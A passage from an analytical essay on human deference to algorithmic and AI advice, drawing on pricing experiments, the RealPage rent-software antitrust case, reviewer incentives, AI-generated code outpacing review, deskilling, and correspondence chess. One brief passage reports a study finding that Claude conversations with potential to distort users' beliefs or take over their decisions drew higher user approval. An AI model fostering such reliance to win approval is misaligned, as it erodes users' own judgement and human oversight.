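People without an algorithm gradually learned to keep prices high together, but access to an algorithm designed to do that seems to have hindered them. In the main analysis, prices in the fifth market were significantly lower in both algorithm groups than in the group without an algorithm. A simpler comparison of group averages confirmed this only for the group with a veto.

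The veto reduced the firms' earnings but benefited their customers. When both firms delegated fully, each earned 120 a round. When both took recommendations that they could override, each earned about 69. They earned less because both could refuse, but this does not mean that a firm that refused lost to one that followed. When only one firm delegated, it earned 57 a round and its opponent earned 95.

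In about a third of these mixed markets, the opponent repeatedly undercut the algorithm and then set a price of 1 to reset it. Firms that had delegated earned 21 a round against this tactic, compared with 90 in the other mixed markets. The undercutter earns at most 105 a round on average, less than the 120 available from cooperating. Normann and colleagues suggest that these participants cared more about beating their opponents than about maximizing their own earnings. That aim would be sensible in any contest that rewards rank.

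The argument from competition assumes that following the advice helps a firm beat its rivals. A credit model's advice may do that by helping a bank find good borrowers first. But a firm that follows advice to keep prices high leaves customers for its competitors, so rivalry is a reason to refuse that advice. The experiment can't show whether competition would drive reviewers out of business, because nobody could go bankrupt. The participants were also mostly young, with an average age of about 24, and earned less than €20 each on average.

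Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025), in *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, found people more willing to follow advice that benefited a group of rivals. They put 129 online participants into groups of three. Each participant ran a firm and chose how much to produce over 25 rounds. The more the group produced, the lower the price. If every firm responds as profitably as it can to the others, each produces 24.75 units. The three would earn more if each produced only 16.5.

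Some groups received no advice. In others, an algorithm calculated each firm's most profitable response to what its competitors had just produced, and either gave each participant their own figure or gave everyone the average. A further set of groups received individual figures that the researchers had lowered by 8.25 units without the participants' knowledge.

By the last round, people with the lowered advice were producing about 6.1 units fewer than people with no advice and earning about 265 points more per round. They also produced about 3.4 units fewer than people whose individual advice was not lowered, but the difference in profit between those two groups was not statistically significant.

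Competition doesn't explain why they held back, because a firm could earn more in the short run by refusing to, as in the pricing experiment. If two firms each produced 16.5 units, the third would earn about 817 points by doing the same and 1,089 by producing 33. Rebholz and colleagues could not tell whether participants treated the advice as a clue to what others would do or simply stayed close to the number on the screen. The two experiments may have differed partly because a firm undercut on price lost all its customers at once, while a firm whose rivals overproduced only had to accept a somewhat lower price. Participants in the quantity experiment therefore had less reason to lose faith in the advice after a single round.

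### RealPage and the rents that landlords charge

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), a US Justice Department notice that reprints the government's antitrust complaint, alleges that competing landlords gave the company private data on their leases and occupancy, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them. RealPage estimated that it had at least 80% of the market for this kind of software.

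The complaint describes advice that becomes more valuable as rivals adopt it. When one landlord raises rents, the software recommends increases to nearby landlords, and their increases feed into later recommendations. A landlord who raises rents alone may lose tenants to the building next door, but the risk is smaller if that building is raising its rents too. One RealPage executive said that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other".

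Rivalry may well help explain why landlords bought the software, because RealPage told potential clients that it would help them outperform competing properties by 2% to 7%. It explains much less well why they accepted the recommendations, because a landlord who turns down an increase while the neighbours accept theirs can fill more apartments. RealPage itself advertised that the product curbed landlords' instinct to cut prices sharply in a weak market. In 2023, one landlord complained that the software recommended increases at a property with too many vacancies, even though rents at similar properties were falling.

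How often landlords overrode the software depends on how close the final price must be to the recommendation to count as accepting it. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final price was within 1% of it, and by this measure landlords accepted 40% to 50% of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. But nearly 60% of final prices were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%.

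The Justice Department argues that the narrow measure understates the software's influence, which seems right in some cases. A manager who would have charged $2,000 might see a recommendation of $2,080 and settle on $2,040. RealPage would count that as a rejection, although the advice raised the rent by $40. The wider measures can overstate the software's influence, because they count a manager who would have charged $2,050 anyway as following the advice. Managers and software both respond to the local market, so their prices would often be close even if the advice had no effect. Measuring deference would require knowing what managers would have charged without the recommendation.

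The complaint also describes how RealPage made refusing harder than accepting. Managers had to respond to the recommendations every morning. They could accept many at once but had to reject them one at a time, with a specific business reason for each, and preferring a different price did not count as a reason. The reasons went to a RealPage pricing adviser, who could take a disagreement to the manager's boss. RealPage also pressed clients to turn on a setting that accepted recommendations automatically. By default, it covered changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week. RealPage trained its advisers to get reluctant clients to turn the setting on with a limit of 0%, so that the advisers would later only have to persuade them to raise the limit.

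One RealPage client complained that it was "almost like we made it hard to do anything but" take the recommendations. If the allegations are accurate, RealPage's design and the managers' own bosses explain much of the acceptance. RealPage may have needed these measures because competition gave managers a reason to charge less.

The Justice Department announced a proposed settlement in November 2025. The settlement would stop the software from using competitors' private data when it sets rents, and would allow such data in training only if it was at least a year old. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices. According to the law firm Reed Smith, users would have to set the limits for automatic acceptance themselves, and RealPage could not require them to accept a recommended price. The judgment would last seven years, though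 the government could end it after four. A monitor would check compliance for at least the first three years.

Common Dreams, a news site, reported that the deal included no financial penalty or admission of guilt. It quoted Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, who called the deal a sham and argued that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reported that in October 2026 a federal court approved settlements of a separate, private lawsuit on behalf of renters. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official website for those settlements, notes that the settling companies deny wrongdoing and that the court did not decide who was right. The account of how RealPage won acceptance therefore remains the government's allegation.

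The limits on data may do more to encourage refusals than the new rules on acceptance. A landlord who can no longer count on neighbouring landlords getting similar advice has a stronger reason to reject a recommended rent increase that might leave apartments empty.

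## Blame, effort and lost skill as reasons to stop refusing

If the government's account is right, managers who used RealPage's software had reasons to accept its recommendations that had nothing to do with other landlords. Refusing took longer, and it could bring a call from the boss. People in courts, public hospitals and other organisations without competitors face similar pressures, so these pressures alone could produce a good deal of deference.

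### Blame for a failed override

If the loan officer approves the bakery against the model's advice and the bakery defaults, the file will show that she overruled the model, and she will have to explain why. If she had approved a different borrower on the model's recommendation and that borrower had defaulted, she could have cited the recommendation. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Allan Tucker, a professor of artificial intelligence at Brunel University, similarly suggested that doctors might see agreeing with an AI as less risky than having to defend a decision to overrule it.

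A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let w be the probability, in the officer's own judgement, that the advice is wrong. She suffers a penalty K if she overrides the advice and turns out to be mistaken, and a penalty k if she follows it and turns out to be mistaken. She gets no credit for being right. She then does better to override only if

w·k > (1 − w)·K, or w > K/(K + k)

If the penalties are equal, she overrides whenever she thinks the advice is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty for a failed override is five times the penalty for following bad advice, she needs to be 83% sure the advice is wrong. Even after reading the file carefully, she would follow advice that she thought had an 80% chance of being wrong. The bank would want her to refuse that advice if it loses the same amount from either mistake. It could correct this by rewarding overrides that prove right.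 With penalties of 5 and 1, a reward of 4 brings the threshold back to 50%.

The penalties also depend on which mistakes come to light. A bank sees which loans default, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. The officer therefore risks little by wrongly declining a loan, whether the AI recommended declining or approving it. So fear of blame should make her cautious about lending rather than obedient to the AI. If she almost never overrides it in either direction, something besides fear of blame is probably involved. For doctors, malpractice law can also penalize wrongly accepting advice differently from wrongly refusing it.

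Some employees may instead worry that a boss who sees them agree with the software every time will wonder why the organisation needs them.

### Conformity to advice that is plainly wrong

People sometimes follow an AI even when they could easily see that it is wrong. In four studies reported in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025), 1,445 online workers classified images with the help of AI recommendations. The studies drew on social psychology experiments that test whether people will go along with an obviously wrong answer. Many workers followed the AI's wrong recommendations, even though the tasks were easy enough to do perfectly on their own.

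*Turning Off Your Better Judgement*, an earlier conference paper (Liel and Zalmanson, 2023), reported results from three studies with 1,085 workers. Workers followed wrong recommendations on 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks, and they were more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than identical advice from people.

Lack of skill can't explain these results, although inattention might explain some of them. Liel and Zalmanson also measured how uncomfortable people felt about disagreeing with the AI, and found that this discomfort accounted for part of the effect. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed the discomfort directly would provide, because people who doubt what they see may both feel uneasy and follow the advice. Clients can also refuse to pay online workers for work they dislike, so some workers may have assumed the AI's answer was the one the client wanted.

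Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had a large effect on real life. That is encouraging for decisions such as the bakery's loan, but less so for an officer who handles 200 small applications a day and rarely hears what became of the applicants.

### The price of vigilance

Checking is tiring, and it finds errors less often as the AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. As AI errors become rarer, employers have to pay more to keep people looking for them, which Bastani and Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) sets out a general model that includes their results as a special case.

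In the model, the AI is wrong with probability p. A worker chooses a level of effort e between 0 and 1, which the employer can't observe. The effort costs the worker c(e) and gives a probability q(e) of catching an error if there is one. If the employer pays R for each correct decision, the worker's expected payoff is

R·[1 − p + p·q(e)] − c(e)

The worker will increase effort until a little more of it costs as much as it earns:

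R·p·q′(e) = c′(e)

The worker earns extra pay for effort only when the AI is wrong, so p appears on the left-hand side. To keep effort steady as p falls, the employer has to raise R in proportion to 1/p.

Suppose that q(e) = e and c(e) = $5·e², so that full concentration on one loan file costs the officer the equivalent of $5. The effort needed to catch 60% of mistakes costs her $1.80 per file, but to get her to make that effort, the bank must pay her $60 per correct decision if its model is wrong 10% of the time, and $600 if it is wrong 1% of the time.

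The payment is so large because the bank rewards her for every correct decision, and nearly all of them would have been correct anyway. Pay in this model also can't fall below zero. If the bank could instead fine her $600 for each mistake she let through, she would make the same effort, and the fines would average only $2.40 per file. Few people would accept a job on those terms, but the threat of dismissal can work much the same way. I therefore expect the problem to be milder for professionals with careers to protect than for people who do piecework online.

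Yin and colleagues prove that better-designed bonuses don't remove the problem as long as pay depends only on accuracy, although the minimum payment they derive for the general case grows much more slowly as errors become rarer. Paying the officer to catch planted errors does remove it. If the bank plants a mistake in 2% of files and pays her $300 for each one she catches, she has the same incentive to check, at an average cost of $3.60 per file, which stays the same however accurate the model becomes.

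Under the model's assumptions, checking never leads anyone to reject good advice. But the loan officer in the earlier example overrode 3% of good recommendations, so her checking would stop improving accuracy once the AI was right about 95% of the time. Beyond that point, no bonus for accuracy would give her a reason to check.

Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua that fits the theory. Recruiters assessed résumés with the help of either a better AI or a worse one that was right 75% of the time. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice. Those with the worse AI were more alert and got better at the task. Similarly, the reviewers of AI-drafted briefs who expected few errors looked up the data much less often. Neither experiment varied how much people earned for catching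 mistakes, so the results support the link between accuracy and effort but not the sums of money.

These results look like automation bias, but some of the neglect may be a reasonable response to the job's incentives. An officer can check as much as her pay makes worthwhile, even though the bank needs her to check more. Training her to distrust the model would do little to change that.

### More work than people can review

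Even conscientious reviewers can run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output per engineer within a year. Output meant merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepted. A colleague reviewing a pull request can refuse it, much as the loan officer can refuse a recommendation.

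The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
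| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, but approved about twice as many changes without comment. With more reviewers, the number of changes with a written comment from a person rose by about two-thirds, but the total number of changes tripled. Towards the end, the company also gave up the veto on some changes, letting them through after an AI review with no person approving them.

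Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. A reviewer can also read a change carefully and have no comments, so it is unclear how many mistakes the missing reviews would have caught.

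Other programmers report a similar burden. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) analysed survey answers from 239 people, 77.8% of whom had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied open-source projects, where outsiders can propose changes to shared code, and found that most of the changes people had made with AI were closed without any explicit review. Many open-source projects have no sales to lose, so review can evidently become minimal without much commercial pressure.

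### Habit

Reliance may also grow simply because people get used to following advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this with one equation:

next reliance = (1 − δ)·reliance + η·(1 − reliance)

The number η measures how strongly each round of advice builds reliance among decisions that don't yet follow it, and δ measures how quickly existing reliance fades.

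Suppose that η = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, and that an officer starts with no reliance. Her reliance is 0.05 after one round and 0.097 after two. It passes one half after 15 rounds and reaches about 0.59 after 20. In the long run it settles at η/(η + δ), or about 0.83, where growth and fading balance. A check made when an organisation first deploys an AI therefore does not limit how much people will rely on it later.

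The long-run level of reliance depends on both numbers. Reliance might fade faster if the bank had officers decide some files without the model. If this raised δ to 0.05, reliance would settle at one half. The equation has no term for the quality of the advice or the behaviour of rivals, so it describes how habit alone could produce deference.

This is a simplified model, not one fitted to data, and people don't always behave this way. With fixed values of η and δ, reliance can fall only if it starts above its long-run level. The Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool and then returned to their old habits would fit the model only if the tool's introduction had pushed their reliance above that level. In the pricing experiment, fewer participants used the algorithm as they gained experience, probably because they had seen it lose money. A better model would let η fall when advice disappoints.

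### Lost skill

People who rarely work without an AI may lose the skill they need to catch its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025). The clinics then switched it on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

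Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the result held after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

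Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that workload could explain the fall. Colonoscopies in the data, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The real increase was probably larger, because the study left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the software arrived. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose their skill in three months, and suggested they might just have changed their habits. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of lost skill and pointed out that the season or the mix of patients might have mattered.

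A later trial in Norway found no such fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3% before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant. The confidence intervals exclude a fall as steep as the Polish estimate in either group, but not a smaller one. AI may even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only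 six doctors.

All these studies measured what doctors found on their own. None tested whether the doctors became worse at rejecting an AI's wrong suggestions, the skill that a veto requires.

In theory, a more accurate AI makes skill harder to maintain. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a worker who learns by dealing with the AI's failures and forgets when the AI does the work. To keep their skill constant, people must work on a share of cases equal to

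h = γ/(φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the speed of learning and γ is the speed of forgetting. If φ is ten times γ, people need to work on 50% of cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 91% when it fails 1% of the time.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that people learn only from failures. *The Institutional Window* also considers a version in which checking correct output builds skill, and shows that the required share still rises as the AI improves unless checking correct output teaches as much as dealing with a failure. If it teaches half as much, the share in the same example rises only from about 15% to about 17%. A bank could probably manage that, provided its officers really check the files.

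### How rivalry could add to these pressures

The best evidence that rivalry strengthens any of these pressures concerns blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges temporarily followed recommendations to detain more often just before re-election. An election gives an opponent a reason to publicise a release that went badly, whereas a needless detention rarely makes news. But the judges may have wanted to look tough to voters whether or not a recommendation could protect them from blame, and an election is only loosely similar to a market.

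Competition could also make vigilance harder to pay for. According to Wharton, an employer facing the contracting paradox might delay adopting advanced AI, choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, or rely on the AI entirely and accept occasional failures. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports a related result by Athey and colleagues, in which an organisation may hold back investment in reliability so that people continue to gather information. A bank with no competitors could hold back for years, but one with competitors might lose good borrowers to lenders with better models, which would make relying on the AI more attractive. This prediction is theoretical and, like the general argument from competition, is weakened by the fact that badly run firms often survive.

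*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) tested haste and the fear of losing money, two pressures that competition can bring. In the study, 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong half the time. Everyone could earn a $0.50 bonus for each correct answer. In one condition people also lost $0.80 for each wrong answer, and in another they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus.

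With the time limit, people took about 20 seconds per review instead of 30, and their accuracy fell slightly. When the AI explained its advice, people under the time limit were worse at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice. Fines did not improve people's use of the advice overall, and those who saw no explanation became somewhat worse at sticking to a correct answer. However, pressure had a significant effect only on accuracy in the statistical models, so the experiment is better evidence that haste leads to mistakes than that it leads to deference. The participants also were not competing with anyone.

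Competition might even make people conform less to AI advice. Workers in Liel and Zalmanson's study conformed less when more seemed to depend on their decisions, and more depends on a decision when a rival punishes mistakes.

Competitive pressure most likely affects workload through the targets that employers set. He and colleagues mention that Shopify told employees to make effective use of AI and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt it. Executives may make such demands because they fear falling behind. In the company that He and colleagues studied, though, output changed little when the company announced its target. Output rose as individual developers took up AI and gained experience with it, although the target prompted many of them to start. The study doesn't compare the company with a similar one under less competitive pressure, so it can't separate the effect of rivals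 from the effect of code becoming easier to produce.

Competition between AI companies could also strengthen habit. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that might distort people's beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions. Severe cases of even the most common type occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more approval than average. A company that trains its AI to win high ratings could therefore increase reliance, which would mean a higher η in Oberman's equation. However, these conversations were mostly about private matters such as relationships, and a bank might choose its credit model on very different grounds.

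Competition would probably take longest to affect skill. Practice without the AI costs money now, while the benefit comes later and may go to another employer if the trained person leaves. A firm under pressure to cut costs therefore has a reason to reduce such practice. The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies can't show whether firms do this, because neither compared clinics that faced different amounts of competition.

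## Correspondence chess, where engines are allowed and time is ample

Correspondence chess is intensely competitive but has few of the other pressures that lead people to defer to AI. Opponents send each other moves over months or years. They have no boss to please and no patient or borrower who might sue them. The International Correspondence Chess Federation, which runs the world championship, requires every rated event to allow computers (ICCF, 2026).

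The computers run *engines*, programs that evaluate positions and recommend moves. An engine is an advisory AI here, because the player can always enter a different move, and only the result of the game counts. ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* gives the standard time limit as 10 moves in 50 days, plus 30 days' leave a year. Finalists often play 16 games at once, but they still have far more time per decision than a loan officer.

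The rules may not guarantee that a person makes each decision. Players normally enter their own moves, but a new rule against holding several accounts covers those "run manually and/or automatically", so officials evidently think software could run some accounts. Near the end of a game, players can also claim a result without any human judgement by using a *tablebase*, a database that gives the correct outcome of every position with up to seven pieces.

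Refusing to use an engine at all would be disastrous. *Alexander Dronov, 1946-2023, three-times World Correspondence Chess Champion*, an obituary on Chess.com, puts a modern engine's rating at 3,600. The best human players are rated around 2,850. Under the standard formula, a player rated d points below an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game, or about 0.013 for a gap of 750. This is a rough guide, since engines and people mostly earn their ratings in separate competitions, and days of thought would help the human.

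Having a weaker computer may be enough to put a player at a disadvantage. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) blames a poor result by the Russian team on sanctions that cut off its access to powerful machines. Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world title in 2022, has two servers that together evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second. Competition has clearly forced players to adopt engines, but it is less clear whether it has forced them to play whatever the engines recommend.

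### What people added as engines improved

Before engines were strong, the best players won by wide margins. Hans Berliner won the 5th world championship, which ended in 1968, with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that he scored nine more wins than losses in a 1996 tournament. When he recently checked his old games with modern engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them. Much of the winners' margin therefore probably came from mistakes that an engine would now prevent.

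By 2005, engines could beat nearly everyone, but people could still improve on their play. That year two American amateurs with several computers won a "freestyle" tournament, in which people and engines could team up in any combination, against a field that included grandmasters. Around the same time, the German correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel beat Hydra, one of the strongest chess computers in the world, in a correspondence match with help from other engines. These results suggest that a person who could compare engines and question their moves was better than a single engine, but they don't show how much of the advantage came from the person's judgement and how much from the extra engines.

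Edwards gives more detailed evidence from his own games. Against Carlos Cruzado Dueñas, he reached a position in which the engines of the time favoured castling because it would leave White a pawn ahead. But the resulting ending would have been a certain draw, since Black could block the dark squares. Edwards moved a rook instead and won a different ending. The engines could not search far enough ahead to distinguish the two endings.

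In 2017 Edwards beat Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, with a bishop move he had prepared before the game. The move appears to lose a knight, and his engines rated it a mistake for days. When he had them analyse the position four moves later, their analysis showed that White was winning. Edwards suspects that engines stop exploring lines that look lost early on. He knew where to look because he had written a book about the bishop sacrifice that makes this line work. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, reached the same position soon afterwards and missed the idea.

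The clearest case of an override is Edwards's win against Arild Haugen in a game that began in 2016. The engines recommended a pawn move. Edwards played a different move because he knew how Haugen had answered it in an earlier game, and he prepared a surprise for the expected reply. He thought the surprise gave him chances, though not a forced win. Like the loan officer who has heard about the bakery's new contract, he had relevant information that the software lacked, which here was his knowledge of his opponent's habits.

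Edwards, a champion, chose these examples from his own wins, and he doesn't report how often he refused an engine's first choice and lost half a point as a result. The winning examples he dates also began in 2017 or earlier, before players could run engines based on neural networks, which learn to judge positions instead of relying on rules that programmers wrote. He writes that these engines have changed everything, and that the main remaining hope for people may be slow manoeuvring in positions where the pawns are locked.

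### A world title decided by a clerical error

Edwards tried such a plan in the 32nd world final, which ran from 2020 to 2022. Against Sergey Osipov, he picked an opening that Osipov had previously handled inaccurately and that would give Edwards a long time to manoeuvre. He wanted to lure one of Black's pawns forward to the square b3, and then expected to win by attacking with his rooks. By move 71, the pawn had only reached b5.

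Edwards believed he could force it further, but not within 50 moves. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. He tried another approach, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), he spent thousands of hours trying in vain to win one game.

He still won the title, with two wins and 14 draws. One win came from a clerical error by his opponent, who apparently entered the wrong move. The other was against Steffen Bock, who finished last and seems to have forfeited nearly all his games, many of them in satisfactory positions.

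Three other players, including Osipov, also finished with two wins and 14 draws, and each had beaten Bock too. The tie-break gives more credit for beating opponents who score well. Edwards's other win was against Miroslav Michálek, who finished with 8 points, while the other three players' second wins were against opponents who finished with 7½. Edwards therefore won the tie-break by 68.25 to 68. Without the clerical error, he would have finished half a point behind all three.

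Only four of the 120 games that did not involve Bock had a winner, and Michálek's slip decided one of those. The Spectator reported just one ordinary win among the rest, but Edwards's published results table shows three. People with engines could still beat others with engines, but only in about one game in 40. The table can't show whether the winners had better judgement or better computers.

### Draws in the world championship

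CCLA, the Correspondence Chess League of America, has published results for the first 32 world finals. These are some of them, with the 33rd added:

| Final | Years | Games counted | Draws | Draw rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1950–53 | 85 | 22 | 26% |
| 5th | 1965–68 | 132 | 49 | 37% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 120 | 52 | 43% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 120 | 43 | 36% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 136 | 74 | 54% |
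| 20th | 2004–11 | 105 | 71 | 68% |
| 25th | 2009–13 | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| 27th | 2011–14 | 136 | 120 | 88% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 136 | 127 | 93% |
| 31st | 2019–22 | 136 | 121 | 89% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 136 | 119 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 136 | 126 | 93% |

The draw rate in the 32nd final would be 97% without Bock's games. The rate had already reached 88% in a final that ended in 2014, so older engines, better databases and more careful players must explain most of the rise, although Edwards mainly blames neural networks.

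The champions also won fewer games. Marjan Šemrl won six games and lost none in the 24th final. ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final* shows that Aleksandr Dronov needed only three wins. In the 30th, according to the Chessgames.com page *Andrey Kochemasov*, the champion was the only player to win two games, and five players drew every game.

The 33rd final had ten joint champions. Dronov, one of the players, died in December 2023. According to his obituary, he had drawn six games, which left ten unfinished. In a forum thread, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023), contributors noticed that nine wins had appeared in the results after a player dropped out, and one explained that Dronov had died. ICCF's *World Championship 33 Final* lists Dronov as losing to Olaf Hesse, one of the ten champions.

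In *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, one contributor counted 126 draws in that final and no decisive games. That leaves ten of the 136 games, so the ten champions were almost certainly the players who had not finished their games with Dronov when he died, and the six who had already drawn with him missed the title. Every game that both players completed seems to have been a draw. Since January 2026, ICCF has usually sent a dead player's unfinished games to adjudicators.

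The same contributor counted 13 draws and no wins so far in the 34th final, which began in 2024. In that year's candidates' stage, the round before the final, the contributor counted one decisive game out of 137. In *Not all draws are the same* (November 2025), Nickel put the draw rate at around 98% in many tournaments.

### Whether people still improve the moves

One explanation for all these draws is that people no longer improve on what the engine recommends. Another is that chess is a draw when both sides play well. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote in the 19th century that experts agreed on this, although 75% of the games in his 1886 title match had a winner. If the second explanation is right, a person could still be finding better moves than the engine without winning any more games.

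Game results would be very weak evidence of whether a player improves on the engine. Suppose an engine playing alone would lose 2% of its games at this level, and a skilled player using it could cut this to 1%. Over the 16 games of a final, the engine alone would have a 72% chance of not losing a game, compared with 85% for the player. Researchers would need about 2,300 games from each, the equivalent of about 145 finals, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

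People might also improve on their engines' moves but gain no advantage because their opponents do so equally. Edwards argues that there are so many draws because every correspondence grandmaster has learned to work well with engines and puts in a huge amount of time. Games between two such players cannot show how either would do against an engine playing alone.

Contributors to *ELO rating* disagreed about whether human guidance still helps. One argued that it is essential in the opening because engines can't calculate far enough ahead with so many pieces on the board. Another replied that people are no longer a competitive factor, noting that the loser of the one decisive candidates' game had played a move outside the engine's top five. They also argued over a qualifying game in which Black captured with the wrong piece. The first contributor took this as a sign that engines could still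 improve. The second checked the position with a weak engine, which immediately identified the capture as a blunder, and blamed the player for interfering.

That player may have overridden the engine or simply entered the wrong move, as Michálek apparently did. Either way, people's mistakes are easier to see in recent results than their improvements, partly because a blunder loses a game at once, while a good decision may only keep a draw.

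The players' best argument is that they choose which positions the engine analyzes. With White, Edwards looks for locked positions and avoids long forced sequences that give an opponent's computer a clear route to a draw. With Black, he does the opposite. In the 32nd final, he answered Thomas Schwetlick and Francisco Pessoa with forcing lines in which he expected the engine to find a draw, and it did. He also thinks it would be "daft" to accept an engine's top choice automatically when it rates several moves almost equally.

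An override rate would help show how much of this steering goes on, but there seems to be no published count of how often players depart from the engine's first choice. ICCF's game archive is free, so somebody could run an engine on the games and compare its choices with the players' moves. But the first choice depends on the engine, the computer and how long the engine runs. Edwards's winning move against Lobanov would count as an override at move 12, but his engines agreed with it once they had analysed the position at move 16. Many other departures would be choices between equally good moves, so both the gain and the loss in the formula for the value of a veto would be close to zero.

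A direct test would be to enter an account that always plays the engine's first choice. Edwards calls it a fantasy that anyone could draw with correspondence players by running an engine on a laptop, and challenges those who believe it to prove it. One of the Lichess contributors predicted that three minutes of engine time per move would be enough to draw every game, but knew nobody willing to make the effort. Until somebody runs this test, the results fit either explanation. In either case, a top player's right to refuse the engine's move now rarely changes who wins.

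### Changing the scoring or the starting position

Organisers have tried to make results more informative. Nickel helped set up a tournament to test a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist from Slovenia, as a tie-break. It was due to start on 15 November 2025, with 13 strong players and 78 games. According to readers' comments on Nickel's article, including one by Rutar, the winner of a game gets 5 points and the loser gets 0. In a draw, a side with more material, meaning a greater total value of pieces, gets 3 points and the other gets 1. If material is equal, each side gets 2. Nickel expected the first results to take months.

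One reader objected that players would avoid sacrifices, since giving up material could now lose them points even in a draw. Rutar expected White to choose livelier openings, because a level draw would count as a success for Black. The system might also give people more to contribute, since they would have good reason to depart from the advice of engines built for ordinary scoring. This would probably last only until someone adapted an engine to the new rules.

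ICCF has also tried imposed openings, which Uski (2025, *ICCF tries to value draws*) and other forum members discussed. Organisers of engine contests already do this. They choose openings where White's advantage is on the border between a win and a draw, and have each pair of engines play the position twice, once with each colour. A slightly better engine can then win one game and draw the other.

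The openings in the ICCF event need to be close enough to the border between a win and a draw for the players' decisions to affect the result. One participant looked forward to a tournament where "99% of the games will not be draws", but if White won every game, the results would show as little about the players as a series of draws.

### Deference with days to think

Players at this level gain little from being free to reject the engine's advice, even with ample time. A player can spend a week on a move and still find nothing better than the engine's recommendation. Slowing down AI-assisted decisions so that people can review them, as is commonly proposed, likewise helps only when there is a mistake that the reviewer can recognise.

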